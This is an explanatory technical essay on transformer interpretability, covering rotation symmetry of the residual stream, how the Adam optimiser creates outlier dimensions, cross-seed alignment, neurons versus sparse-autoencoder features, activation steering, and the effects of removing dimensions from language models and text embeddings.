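Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, proves that a full transformer gives the same output for every input if we rotate every row of the embedding table and adjust the other matrices to match. Matrices that write to the residual stream have to produce rotated output, and those that read from it have to undo the rotation first. The same rotation has to apply at every layer because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Van Nierop's formula gives the rotation 293,761 independent parameters in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions.

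The proof depends on how the model normalises its hidden states. RMSNorm divides the vector by a number that depends only on its length, which a rotation preserves. The difficulty is that the model then multiplies each dimension by its own learned weight, usually called a gain. Suppose the gains are 3 and 1. RMSNorm turns (2, 2) into (1, 1), the gains turn that into (3, 1), and the readout weights (1, 0) give an output of 3. If we rotate the state and the readout weights by 90 degrees but leave the gains unchanged, the output drops to 1.

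Multiplying the gains into the next matrix before rotating solves this problem. The readout weights become (3, 0), the gains become 1 and 1, and the output stays at 3 after any rotation. Van Nierop's derivation covers the division and the subtraction of the mean but not the gains, so a real model needs this extra step. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the rotation must also leave the vector of all ones unchanged, unless we first build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

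### Training makes some axes special

The symmetry shows that the axes could be arbitrary, but training may not leave them that way. If training did leave them arbitrary, each feature would spread over all the coordinates, and no single coordinate would stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this on a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, they found between 20 and 60 outlier dimensions, meaning dimensions that reached an absolute value above 6 somewhere in a test batch.

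For a measure without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a hidden state with entries $x_j$ and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\tfrac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\big(\tfrac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\big)^2}.$$

If features point in random directions, a hidden state's entries should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Changing one of 1,000 standard Gaussian entries to 40 raises the kurtosis to about 380. The kurtosis of the trained model's hidden states was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated those states. The heavy tails therefore depended on the axes the model was trained in.

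The normalisation's per-dimension gains don't seem to cause the heavy tails, because the tails were at least as heavy in a model whose normalisation had one shared gain and no mean subtraction. Rotating this model after training barely changed its loss, which rules out rounding errors in the forward pass as the cause.

They then trained models with fixed random rotations built in. In one model, every block read from and wrote to the stream through the same rotation. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the vectors inside the blocks had heavy tails as before. In another, every read and write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost disappeared inside the blocks too. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work.

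This left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves along the gradient whichever axes we use. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), Adam moves along the gradient too.

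Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had not tested Adam directly, but Caples and Neuhaus did in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two optimisers. With Adam, kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. It stayed at about the Gaussian value throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, whose updates don't depend on the axes. Both models reached the same loss, though SGD took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference isn't due to one model being worse.

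Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in a model ten times as large, with a kurtosis of 140 under Adam, 70 under the related optimiser RMSProp and about 3 under SGD. Their SGD model performed worse than the others, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. To avoid this problem, they developed OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that changes its axes by rotating the gradients before computing its running averages. OrthoAdam and a change to the attention formula together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without hurting performance. The attention change alone hadn't removed the outliers.

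Together, these experiments are strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, but much weaker evidence about ordinary dimensions. A model with five extreme dimensions and more than a thousand arbitrary ones would also have high kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues suspect that even the extreme dimensions are an artefact of the optimiser and don't correspond to anything meaningful in the text. So we can't use special axes as a reason to expect dimension 308 to mean something.

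The axes may also be less special in newer models. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that simplified forms of Muon, SOAP and other recent optimisers can be rewritten as a variant of Adam running in rotated coordinates. But the embedding and output matrices usually still get Adam-style updates, so we would have to measure models trained this way to find out whether their axes are special.

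### Dimension 544 in another copy of the model

If the task determined what each dimension stands for, two models trained on the same data would use their dimensions in the same way. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this with nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 dimensions, trained separately from different random seeds. For a pair of models, he ran the same text through both and found the rotation that brought one set of hidden states as close as possible to the other:

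$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\|A_2 O - A_1\|_F ,$$

where each row of $A_1$ and $A_2$ is a hidden state and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If the two models used the same axes, $R$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $\|R-I\|_F$ would be 0. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, this distance should be about $\sqrt{2\cdot 512} = 32.00$. The average over pairs of models and layers was 31.99, and a test of the rotations' eigenvalues found no detectable difference from random ones. The best renumbering of the dimensions reduced the distance only to 29.6, or by about 7%, which is what McCann would expect from searching for the best match to a random matrix. So dimension 308 in one model does not appear as dimension 87, for example, in another.

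McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in axes that differ by a random rotation. The evidence that the axes differ is stronger than the evidence that the function is the same. Fitting a rotation always produces one, and in directions where the hidden states hardly vary, the data barely constrain the fit, so it will look random anyway. McCann's main evidence for a shared structure comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE trained on one Pythia model reconstructed another's hidden states badly, in most layers worse than predicting their average. After the rotation, it captured between 85% and 99% of the variance.

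However, in a smaller model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, an SAE also captured 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that two models share features. A more direct test compared the tokens on which an SAE's features were active in the two Pythia models. The correlation was close to 0 before the rotation and averaged between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation aligns part of the structure but leaves much unexplained.

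The rotations could also look random even if a few axes were special. If five outlier dimensions in one model exactly matched five in the other, the distance after the best renumbering would fall by only about half a percent.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar result for models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Oskin aligned two models from different seeds by the directions their unembedding matrices read. Even after this alignment, the directions the two models used for concepts in earlier layers were about 90° apart, no closer than those of unrelated models. Oskin also trained 25 models with 13 fixed rotations built in, and the choice of rotation made no difference to their quality.

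Karwa and Singh gave dimension 544 of BERT's sentence vectors the top importance score for negation. That claim is about one set of published weights, and anyone who downloads them can check it. If someone trained BERT again from a different seed, these results give no reason to expect dimension 544 to respond to negation, and perhaps no single dimension would. Neither McCann nor Oskin tested BERT, but anyone who claims that the index carries over to another model needs to show evidence. The number of dimensions needed to detect negation might carry over better, though it also depends on the axes.

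Even continued training can change the axes. McCann compared an early checkpoint of one Pythia model (step 3,000) with the final one (step 143,000) at layer 3. The rotation that best aligned them was 16.81 from the identity, about half the distance for separately trained models. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but it suggests that a ranking is worth repeating after long further training.

### Units that don't depend on the axes

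We can still identify a unit after a rotation if we define it by its role in the network rather than its position in the embedding vector. The table compares single dimensions with three alternatives.

| Unit | Same after rotating the stream? | What someone must choose first | What the units leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| MLP neuron | Yes | Nothing | Attention blocks and the embedding table |
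| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Yes, if the autoencoder is rotated too | Number of features, sparsity penalty, training data and seed | Reconstruction error |
| Direction tied to an output | Yes | The output and the prompts | Whatever doesn't affect that output |

Dimensions do well in the last two columns because they always add up to the whole hidden state and require no training.

### MLP neurons

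A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, and this fixes the neurons' axes. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, and the function sets negative values to zero. The result is (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation changes what the network computes, so we can't choose the axes freely. We can still renumber the neurons, because that doesn't change what each one computes, so neuron 12 in one model need not match neuron 12 in another.

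Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared several kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have". They scored every unit on 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their averages. Then they measured how much of the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one remained on 40 new pairs. They also removed the top units to see whether the lead disappeared.

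In the most relevant comparison, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the same MLP blocks' output dimensions, for a similar effect on the verb. Both were scored with integrated gradients. Each neuron writes to many dimensions at once, so a few important neurons can look like many important dimensions.

Circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than those made of neurons. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, a gradient method that, like AttnLRP, treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the lead, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. So part of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from the scoring method.

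Subject–verb agreement with fixed sentence templates is an easy test, and a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 such questions, and changing its activity switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. But most of the 257 neurons remained outside the six groups, and the researchers acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

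### Sparse-autoencoder features

An SAE writes a hidden state as a sum of learned directions:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. With readout weights $v$, feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,(d_i\cdot v)$ and the error contributes $\varepsilon\cdot v$. If the model's output favors "has" by 6.8 and the constant and the features account for 5, the remaining 1.8 comes from the error, which has no interpretation. In the experiments with Llama, the error could be part of a circuit if its score was high enough.

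SAEs vary in how accurately they reconstruct hidden states. The SAE for layer 3 of the final Pythia-70m checkpoint captured 90.7% of the variance in the model's hidden states. Adding features can reduce the error, but it also changes what the features are. One broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and a general feature may stop responding where a more specific one responds instead, a problem known as absorption. Arora, Wu and colleagues cite reconstruction error, splitting and absorption as reasons to prefer neurons. They used published SAEs with eight features per dimension, or 32,768 for a single hidden state in Llama.

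It is also hard to tell whether two SAEs have found the same features. The usual test compares their directions $d_i$ by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the intermediate layers of McCann's Pythia models, features and their best matches in another seed had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. He takes this to mean that the directions agree between models and that only the part of the SAE that detects features goes wrong.

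But that is hard to reconcile with the rest of his results. If the hidden states really differ by a random rotation, the feature directions should differ by the same rotation, and the best matches among a few thousand directions in 512 dimensions should have cosines of around 0.2. One possible explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same initial weights and their directions didn't move far during training, so the high cosines reflect the shared starting point. Training SAEs from different initial weights would show whether this is right. Until someone does that, the high cosines are weak evidence that the features exist independently of the SAE.

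### Directions tied to an output

We can also start from the output and ask which directions affect it. The simplest choice is the readout vector itself. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 0) accounts for the whole output of 2. After the rotation, the same direction has coordinates (0.71, 0.71) and still accounts for 2, because a direction's contribution doesn't depend on the coordinates we use to write it.

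Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, built a decomposition around this idea and applied it to 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It divides each hidden state into four parts:

$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F, \qquad h_P = \hat u\,(\hat u^\top h),$$

where $\hat u$ is the unembedding column of the predicted token, scaled to length 1. Once $h_P$ is out of the way, the method looks for the directions in which the remaining states differ most between prompts. The top few, at most 12, form $D$. The next few, again at most 12, form $S$. $F$ is everything else, which is thousands of dimensions.

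On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the first three parts together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, and this number did not grow with model width. When Guda disturbed the $D$ part, the generated text changed immediately, and the model often began treating the prompt as a different kind of task. Disturbing $S$ did not change the text until some tokens later. The $F$ part is only weakly aligned with the next token's readout, but generation depended on it at every step.

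Once the method has removed the prediction direction, $D$, $S$ and $F$ are all perpendicular to it. They differ in how much the prompts vary along them, although Guda describes $D$ and $S$ as close to the prediction and $F$ as far from it. The small size of the first three parts is less surprising than it sounds, because $P$ has one direction and $D$ and $S$ have at most 12 each, so together they can never span more than 25 dimensions, however wide the model is. Guda argues that the construction doesn't force the result, but this cap limits how much a constant size can show. The interventions are better evidence, because the construction doesn't determine when the text will change.

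The prediction direction also changes with every predicted token, so it can't serve as a fixed unit over a dataset. And it can miss most of what a model's middle layers do. In Oskin's 12-layer models, the attention blocks' output to the residual stream was between 75° and 96° from the final prediction at every layer, so a direct readout missed most of it, even though later blocks could use it.

Replacing the readout vector with the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state can take later layers into account. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used gradients in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* to find which part of a steering vector has an effect. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. Theirs was the average difference between hidden states for contrasting prompts about social norms. The model had to classify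 an action as taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C), and the vector was meant to push it towards one of these judgments.

Gao and colleagues kept the vector the same but changed which letter stood for which meaning. If the vector controlled the judgment, it should have increased the lead of the intended meaning's new letter. On average over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it mostly increased the old letter's lead instead. In the original arrangement, the vector raised the target's lead by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. After the reassignment, it still raised the old letter's lead by 3.00 to 4.13, while the change for the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

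The researchers then computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' logits with respect to the hidden state at one layer. They took the 2 to 16 main directions of these gradients and split the steering vector into a part within the space those directions span and a part perpendicular to it. They tested the two parts on prompts they hadn't used to find the directions.

| Part of the steering vector | Share of squared length | Share of the effect on the letters |
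|---|---|---|
| Within the letter-sensitive directions | 15.4% | 96.3% |
| Perpendicular to them | 84.6% | 1.0% |

In the two-dimensional example, half of the squared length of (2, 2) lies along the second axis and contributes nothing to the output. The imbalance can be far greater in real models. Similarly, the 9.3% of variance that the Pythia SAE failed to reconstruct could matter a great deal for some outputs and not at all for others.

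The result is partly by design, since the researchers chose the directions for their influence on the letters, but it does show how concentrated that influence is. Most of the influence also carried over to other symbols. The part of the vector within the letter-sensitive directions kept 95.0% of the full vector's effect when the options were X, Y and Z, and 83.3% when they were 1, 2 and 3.

These directions explain the choice of a letter, not the judgment behind it. Removing them didn't make the vector follow the meaning any better. On another dataset about social norms, the vectors followed the meaning more closely than the letter. A researcher looking for directions tied to "the model's moral judgment" could easily end up with directions tied to the letter C, because the gradient measures the letter.

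### When the coordinates themselves matter

A single dimension is still the right unit for some engineering problems, because the engineer has to work with individual coordinates. For example, someone who shortens stored text embeddings from 768 numbers to 256 has to decide which numbers to keep. Rotating the embeddings first would leave the similarities between them unchanged, but it would change which information is lost when they are shortened.

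The same is true of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A few extreme values stretch the range the available levels must cover, leaving fewer levels for everything else. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 2 7B to 4 bits with a basic method, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 7.7 to more than 190,000. The perplexity of their own 350-million-parameter model, trained with OrthoAdam and the changed attention formula, rose only from 16.3 to 17.1.

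## Why can removing one dimension break a model when removing half changes little?

Setting two of BERT's 768 dimensions to zero in every layer can lower its score by 28 percentage points on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Yet deleting a random half of the numbers in a text embedding usually lowers its performance by less than a tenth. Other groups have since found similar results for both. The two kinds of experiment differ in where and when researchers remove the dimensions and how they choose them.

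### Two outlier dimensions in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found these fragile dimensions by looking at the learned weight and offset for each dimension in the LayerNorm that ends every layer of BERT. They searched for dimensions where both numbers were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. In the base version of BERT, only dimensions 308 and 381 qualified. (This dimension 308 is real, unlike the one in the invented examples about "has" and "have".)

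Removing a dimension meant setting its weight and offset to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 24 of the model's 110 million parameters. The damage was measured with cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a hidden word. Removing the more damaging of the two outlier dimensions raised cross-entropy from 2.30 to 3.33, and removing both raised it to 4.53. Removing two other dimensions at random gave 2.31, averaged over 1,000 draws. In RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, removing the two outliers raised cross-entropy from 1.99 to 7.85, and in one example the model even replaced words it could see with unrelated ones.

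The damage also depended on the task. Without dimension 308, a fine-tuned BERT lost 23.4 points at rating how similar two sentences are but only 2.2 at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Without dimension 381, it lost 4.4 points on similarity and 22.2 on grammar. These results come from one fine-tuned model per task, so they are only weak evidence that the two dimensions serve different tasks. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned copies. Without dimension 308, the similarity score averaged 56.9 with a standard deviation of 17.4, so a single copy can't reliably show how much one outlier matters to one task. Removing both outliers lowered the average on every task.

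Timing made an even bigger difference. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the two dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT lost 1.4 points on the test of whether one sentence follows from another, and at most 2.9 points on any task. Removing them after fine-tuning lowered the score on the same test by 27.9 points. So the tasks don't require these dimensions, but a model fine-tuned with them depends on them. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that word-vector classifiers trained without the two dominant dimensions performed no worse.

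### Word frequency and the last layer

Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of a token's hidden-state value in an outlier dimension correlates with how often the token occurs in text like BERT's training data, much more strongly than in random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also did the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers, but removal hurt word prediction most in the final ones, so frequency can't explain all of the damage. A vision transformer, which processes no words, also lost 7.6 points on a task with 100 kinds of image when they removed its two outlier dimensions.

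Attention may be part of the explanation. BERT's attention heads often concentrate on punctuation and on the special markers that open and close the text. In the example that Puccetti and colleagues show, this pattern disappeared from the tenth layer after they removed the outliers.

Newer models have outlier dimensions too. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 passages of 100 words through each model and ranked all the values in that layer by absolute size. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%. They then set the outliers to zero and recorded how often each model predicted the next token correctly. The table shows six of the eight models.

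| Model | Outliers | Accuracy with all dimensions | Accuracy without outliers | Different tokens predicted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 and 11,116 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 and 12,030 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 and 11,233 |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 and 1,821 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 and 8,539 |
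| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 and 9,026 |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outliers pushed predictions towards common words, so the models used a wider vocabulary without them. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outliers and zeroed the other 5,084 dimensions, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was still right 4.7% of the time, because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

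At the last layer, we can read each dimension's contribution from the logit. Pythia's outliers together added about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as all the other dimensions combined. They added about the same amount to it in passages where the model predicted "States", which won because the other dimensions favoured it by more. The outliers thus raise the logits of common words by a nearly constant amount, which the other dimensions have to outweigh when another word fits better. Because this amount hardly varies, it would almost vanish if we measured contributions relative to each dimension's average rather than zero.

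Removing outliers doesn't affect every model the same way. Without them, BERT predicted frequent words more often, not less. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the criterion for an outlier may explain the difference. It may also matter that Puccetti and colleagues removed outliers from every layer. Three of the eight newer models don't fit the pattern either. Gemma and OPT hardly changed without their outliers, while StableLM lost accuracy but used far fewer different words.

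### Massive activations

Massive activations are extreme values that occur only at particular tokens, such as the first token or a punctuation mark. Macocco and colleagues distinguish them from outlier dimensions, which are extreme for most inputs. Massive activations are also larger (about 1,000 times the mean) and rarer (typically four or fewer in a whole model). They occur mostly in the middle layers, and none of the eight models had any in the last layer. Earlier studies link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that an attention head can attend to when it has no useful information to add.

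The largest values differ widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) measured absolute values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Values as large as Qwen's distort any count of dimensions based on variance. A few directions accounted for 95% of the variance in Qwen2.5's middle layers, so such a count would find only a handful of dimensions there. Probes could still read grammatical features such as tense and number from those layers with high accuracy.

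### The worst dimension out of thousands

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, removed each dimension, one at a time, from two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They set the dimension to zero at every layer after the input embedding and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the dimensions by how far accuracy fell on 50 questions, then averaged the results at each rank across subjects.

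| Model | All dimensions | Without the worst | Without the 2nd worst | Without the 5th worst | Without the 10th worst | Without the 100th worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 56.53% | 41.97% | 46.81% | 50.71% | 52.39% | 54.25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.30% | 21.97% | 38.67% | 63.44% | 68.98% | 71.97% |

Each column shows the effect of removing one dimension, not all the dimensions up to that rank. Without its worst dimension, Qwen scores below the 25% that guessing would give on four-choice questions. A model that had only lost its knowledge of a subject could still guess, so the score suggests that the model broke down more generally. For example, it may often have failed to produce a valid letter. Roh and colleagues report accuracy but not the models' answers, so we can't tell what went wrong.

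They also used the same 50 questions to choose the worst dimension and to measure its effect, which exaggerates the drop. With thousands of dimensions and only 50 questions, removing some dimensions will seem harmful by luck. For Gemma, 38 positions at the other end of the ranking show an average gain of at least two points, or one question in 50. Unless removing those dimensions really helps, these gains are mostly luck, and luck must produce similar losses too. About 180 positions show a loss of at least two points, so luck can't explain them all. But the hundredth-worst dimension, with an average loss of 2.28 points, could easily rank elsewhere on another 50 questions.

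Roh and colleagues' own data provide a better check on the top of the ranking. They also chose dimensions by the size of their values on a separate set of questions, without looking at accuracy, so selection can't have inflated the resulting drops. For Qwen, removing the first dimension on that list lowered accuracy by 37.55 points, and removing the second lowered it by 49.91. Removing the worst dimensions must therefore lower Qwen's accuracy by about 50 points, and selection can account for little more than one point of the 51.33 in the table. For Gemma, removing the first dimension on the separate list lowered accuracy by 11.40 points, compared with 14.56 for the worst dimension. Selection could explain up to about three points of the larger drop, although the list may also have missed the most damaging dimension for some subjects.

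### Finding critical dimensions by magnitude

The separate list comes from a score that requires only forward passes. For dimension $j$, it is

$$s_j = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} h^{n}_{l,t,j}\right| ,$$

where $h^{n}_{l,t,j}$ is the value at layer $l$ and token $t$ of question $n$. The score averages a dimension over a question's tokens, takes the absolute value, and then averages over questions and layers. A dimension that is 50 on half the tokens and −50 on the other half would score zero.

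On average across subjects, the 100 dimensions with the highest magnitude scores included 89.39% of the ten whose removal did the most damage. A random 100 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would include about 4%, so magnitude gives a useful shortlist. The order within the shortlist is less reliable. In Qwen, removing the dimensions ranked fifth and tenth by magnitude lowered accuracy by only 0.18 and 1.09 points, respectively. In high-school biology, Gemma's top dimension had an average magnitude of 115, but the hundredth had only 1.88, not far above the overall average of 1.17.

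Roh and colleagues argue that the dimensions on the shortlist, which they call "domain-critical", specialise in subjects. However, eight of Gemma's top ten dimensions for biology are also in its top ten for mathematics, and the first four are in the same order. As a control, Roh and colleagues removed dimensions that held the same ranks for a randomly chosen other subject. This did 0.4 to 3.4 points less damage than removing the subject's own dimensions, so there is some specialisation. But the comparison excludes the top-ranked dimension, which is 334 for both biology and mathematics.

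They describe dimension 334 as a marker of the topic because it has high values on words such as "biology" and "Krebs". In a biology question about lipids, its value was 148 on "lipids" but also 118 on "questions" and 116 on a question mark, so the topic words stand out only modestly. Its value on the marker that opens the text was about 2,044, which looks more like a massive activation. Zeroing the dimension at every token removes all of these values. One could find out which of them the model's output depends on by zeroing the dimension at the opening marker alone, and then at all the other tokens.

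The lists of top tokens can also be misleading because the score uses absolute values, while the lists rank tokens by signed value. In two biology questions, dimension 1393, which ranked second, was negative on every token except the opening marker, so its "top" tokens are mostly the ones where it was closest to zero.

Dimension 2106 is a better candidate for a subject-specific dimension. Its highest values fell on "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in one question and on "acids" and "glycerol" in another. Biological terms made up 73% of its top 100 tokens in the biology questions, while general words made up 54% in the mathematics questions. We don't know whether removing it hurts performance on biology more than on other subjects.

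### Deleting half of a text embedding

*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six text encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. The researchers deleted a random half of each finished embedding and repeated this ten times, and the choice of dimensions made little difference. On average, the encoders kept 95% to 98% of their classification performance. In retrieval, five kept between 95% and 99.6%, and the sixth, Contriever, kept 87%.

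The arithmetic of similarity scores helps explain why. Suppose document $a$ ranks above document $b$ for a query $q$. The lead is the sum of $q_j(a_j-b_j)$ over $d$ dimensions, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ per dimension. If we keep $n$ dimensions at random, the expected lead divided by its standard deviation is approximately

$$\frac{m}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1-n/d}} .$$

Suppose 1,000 dimensions contribute to one document's lead in score over another, with a mean contribution of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. If we keep 500 dimensions at random, the expected lead is 3.2 times its standard deviation, and the documents swap places in fewer than one draw in 1,000. If we keep only 100, that ratio falls to 1.05 and they swap in about 15% of draws. If the original lead is a tenth as large, keeping 500 reverses the order in 38% of draws. Documents with nearly equal scores therefore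 change places first as dimensions are removed. The order would also be much less stable if one dimension contributed a huge share of the lead.

Another explanation, from Takeshita and colleagues, is that random deletion removes harmful and useful dimensions together, so the effects partly cancel. When they deleted one dimension at a time, performance often improved. In E5-large, one of the encoders, this happened with 430 of the 1,024 dimensions on the classification benchmark, which they call "degrading dimensions". However, the effects are tiny, as every one of these deletions left the average score between about 0.714 and 0.715.

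They also report that more than 20% of the dimensions of MPNet, another encoder, degrade performance on five of 13 retrieval datasets. Chance could produce this result without a consistent set of harmful dimensions. If every dimension had a 40% chance of degrading performance on each dataset, independently of its effect on the other datasets, about 22% of the dimensions would degrade performance on exactly five.

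Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, tested encoders that take a task instruction along with the text. They kept only the first dimensions of each embedding, and keeping randomly chosen ones gave similar results. gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34 on classification with 2 of its 3,584 dimensions, slightly above the 75.69 that E5-large scored with all 1,024. Most of these tasks have two possible answers, such as whether or not a review is positive, and the instruction specifies what to classify. Removing dimensions hurt retrieval more, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points with 512 dimensions.

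The gap between classification and retrieval widens under heavier compression. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) combined shorter embeddings with fewer bits per number. At 1% of the original storage, gte-Qwen2 kept 96.0% of its retrieval score. At 0.01%, it kept only 5.9% of its retrieval score but 99.5% of its classification score. Classification has another advantage in these tests because researchers train a new classifier on the shortened embeddings, while retrieval compares them directly.

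### Choosing different dimensions for every query

A retrieval system could also drop different dimensions for each query. Dimension Importance Estimation (DIME) first runs an ordinary search and averages the embeddings of the top few documents. It then scores each dimension by

$$u_q(i)=q_i\,p_i,$$

where $q$ is the query's embedding and $p$ is that average. The system keeps the dimensions with the highest scores, sets the rest of the query to zero and searches again. In another version, $p$ is the embedding of an answer that a language model has written. The documents keep all their dimensions, so DIME aims for better results rather than less storage.

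Campagnano, Mallia and Silvestri (2025), in *Unveiling DIME*, reran the original experiments and got similar results. (Two of the three work for Pinecone, which sells a database for embeddings.) They scored each encoder from 0 to 1 by how close relevant documents were to the top of the results. On one test set, Contriever scored 0.674 with all 768 dimensions and 0.729 with only the 20% chosen using an answer from GPT-4. With the same method, ANCE, another encoder with 768 dimensions, fell from 0.643 to 0.091, and it needed about 60% of its dimensions to match its full score. How many dimensions one can remove therefore depends heavily on the encoder, even when a ranking determines which ones to keep.

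DIME doesn't always help, either. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one document, both encoders tested did worse at every level of pruning. One of them, TAS-B, also did worse at every level on a set of financial questions, although Campagnano and colleagues describe gains on that set.

When DIME does help, the gain may come from something other than removing noise. Multiplying the query by the top documents favours dimensions on which they agree, which makes the query more like those documents. The GPT-4 version also adds information that wasn't in the query. Comparing DIME with ordinary feedback, which moves the query towards the same documents but keeps every dimension, would show how much the pruning itself contributes.

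### Where, when and how

The table puts the main experiments side by side.

| What researchers removed | Where | Adaptation afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outliers in fine-tuned BERT | Every layer | None | 84.1 to 56.2 on sentence inference |
| The same two outliers before fine-tuning | Every layer | Fine-tuning | 84.1 to 82.7 on sentence inference |
| Worst dimension in Qwen3 8B | Every layer | None | 73.3% to 22.0% on MMLU |
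| 38 outliers in Qwen2.5 14B | Last layer | None | 49.9% to 32.2% on next-token prediction |
| Half of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B | Last layer | None | 68.1% to about 58% on MMLU |
| Random half of a text embedding | Finished embedding | New classifier for classification, none for retrieval | 87% to 99.6% of performance kept |

Where a dimension is removed matters because a change in an early layer affects every later one, partly through RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state by its root mean square. In an invented example, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers, one of which is 8,000 while the rest are around 10 in size. The root mean square is about 200. Without the outlier it falls to 10, so the next block receives the remaining values at 20 times their usual size. This could explain part of the breakdown in models such as Qwen, though none of these experiments tested it. Removing dimensions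 from a finished text embedding can't cause this problem because no layers follow it.

The effect of removing a dimension also depends on how the vector is used. If an outlier has the same value in every document's embedding, it adds the same amount to every document's score for a given query, so it doesn't change the order of the results. But in next-token prediction, each token has its own weight for that dimension, so a constant value can raise "the" above "States". This fits Takeshita and colleagues' finding that, in five of six encoders, deleting outliers from finished embeddings made no more difference than deleting other dimensions. In the sixth, E5-Mistral, deleting the outliers improved retrieval slightly.

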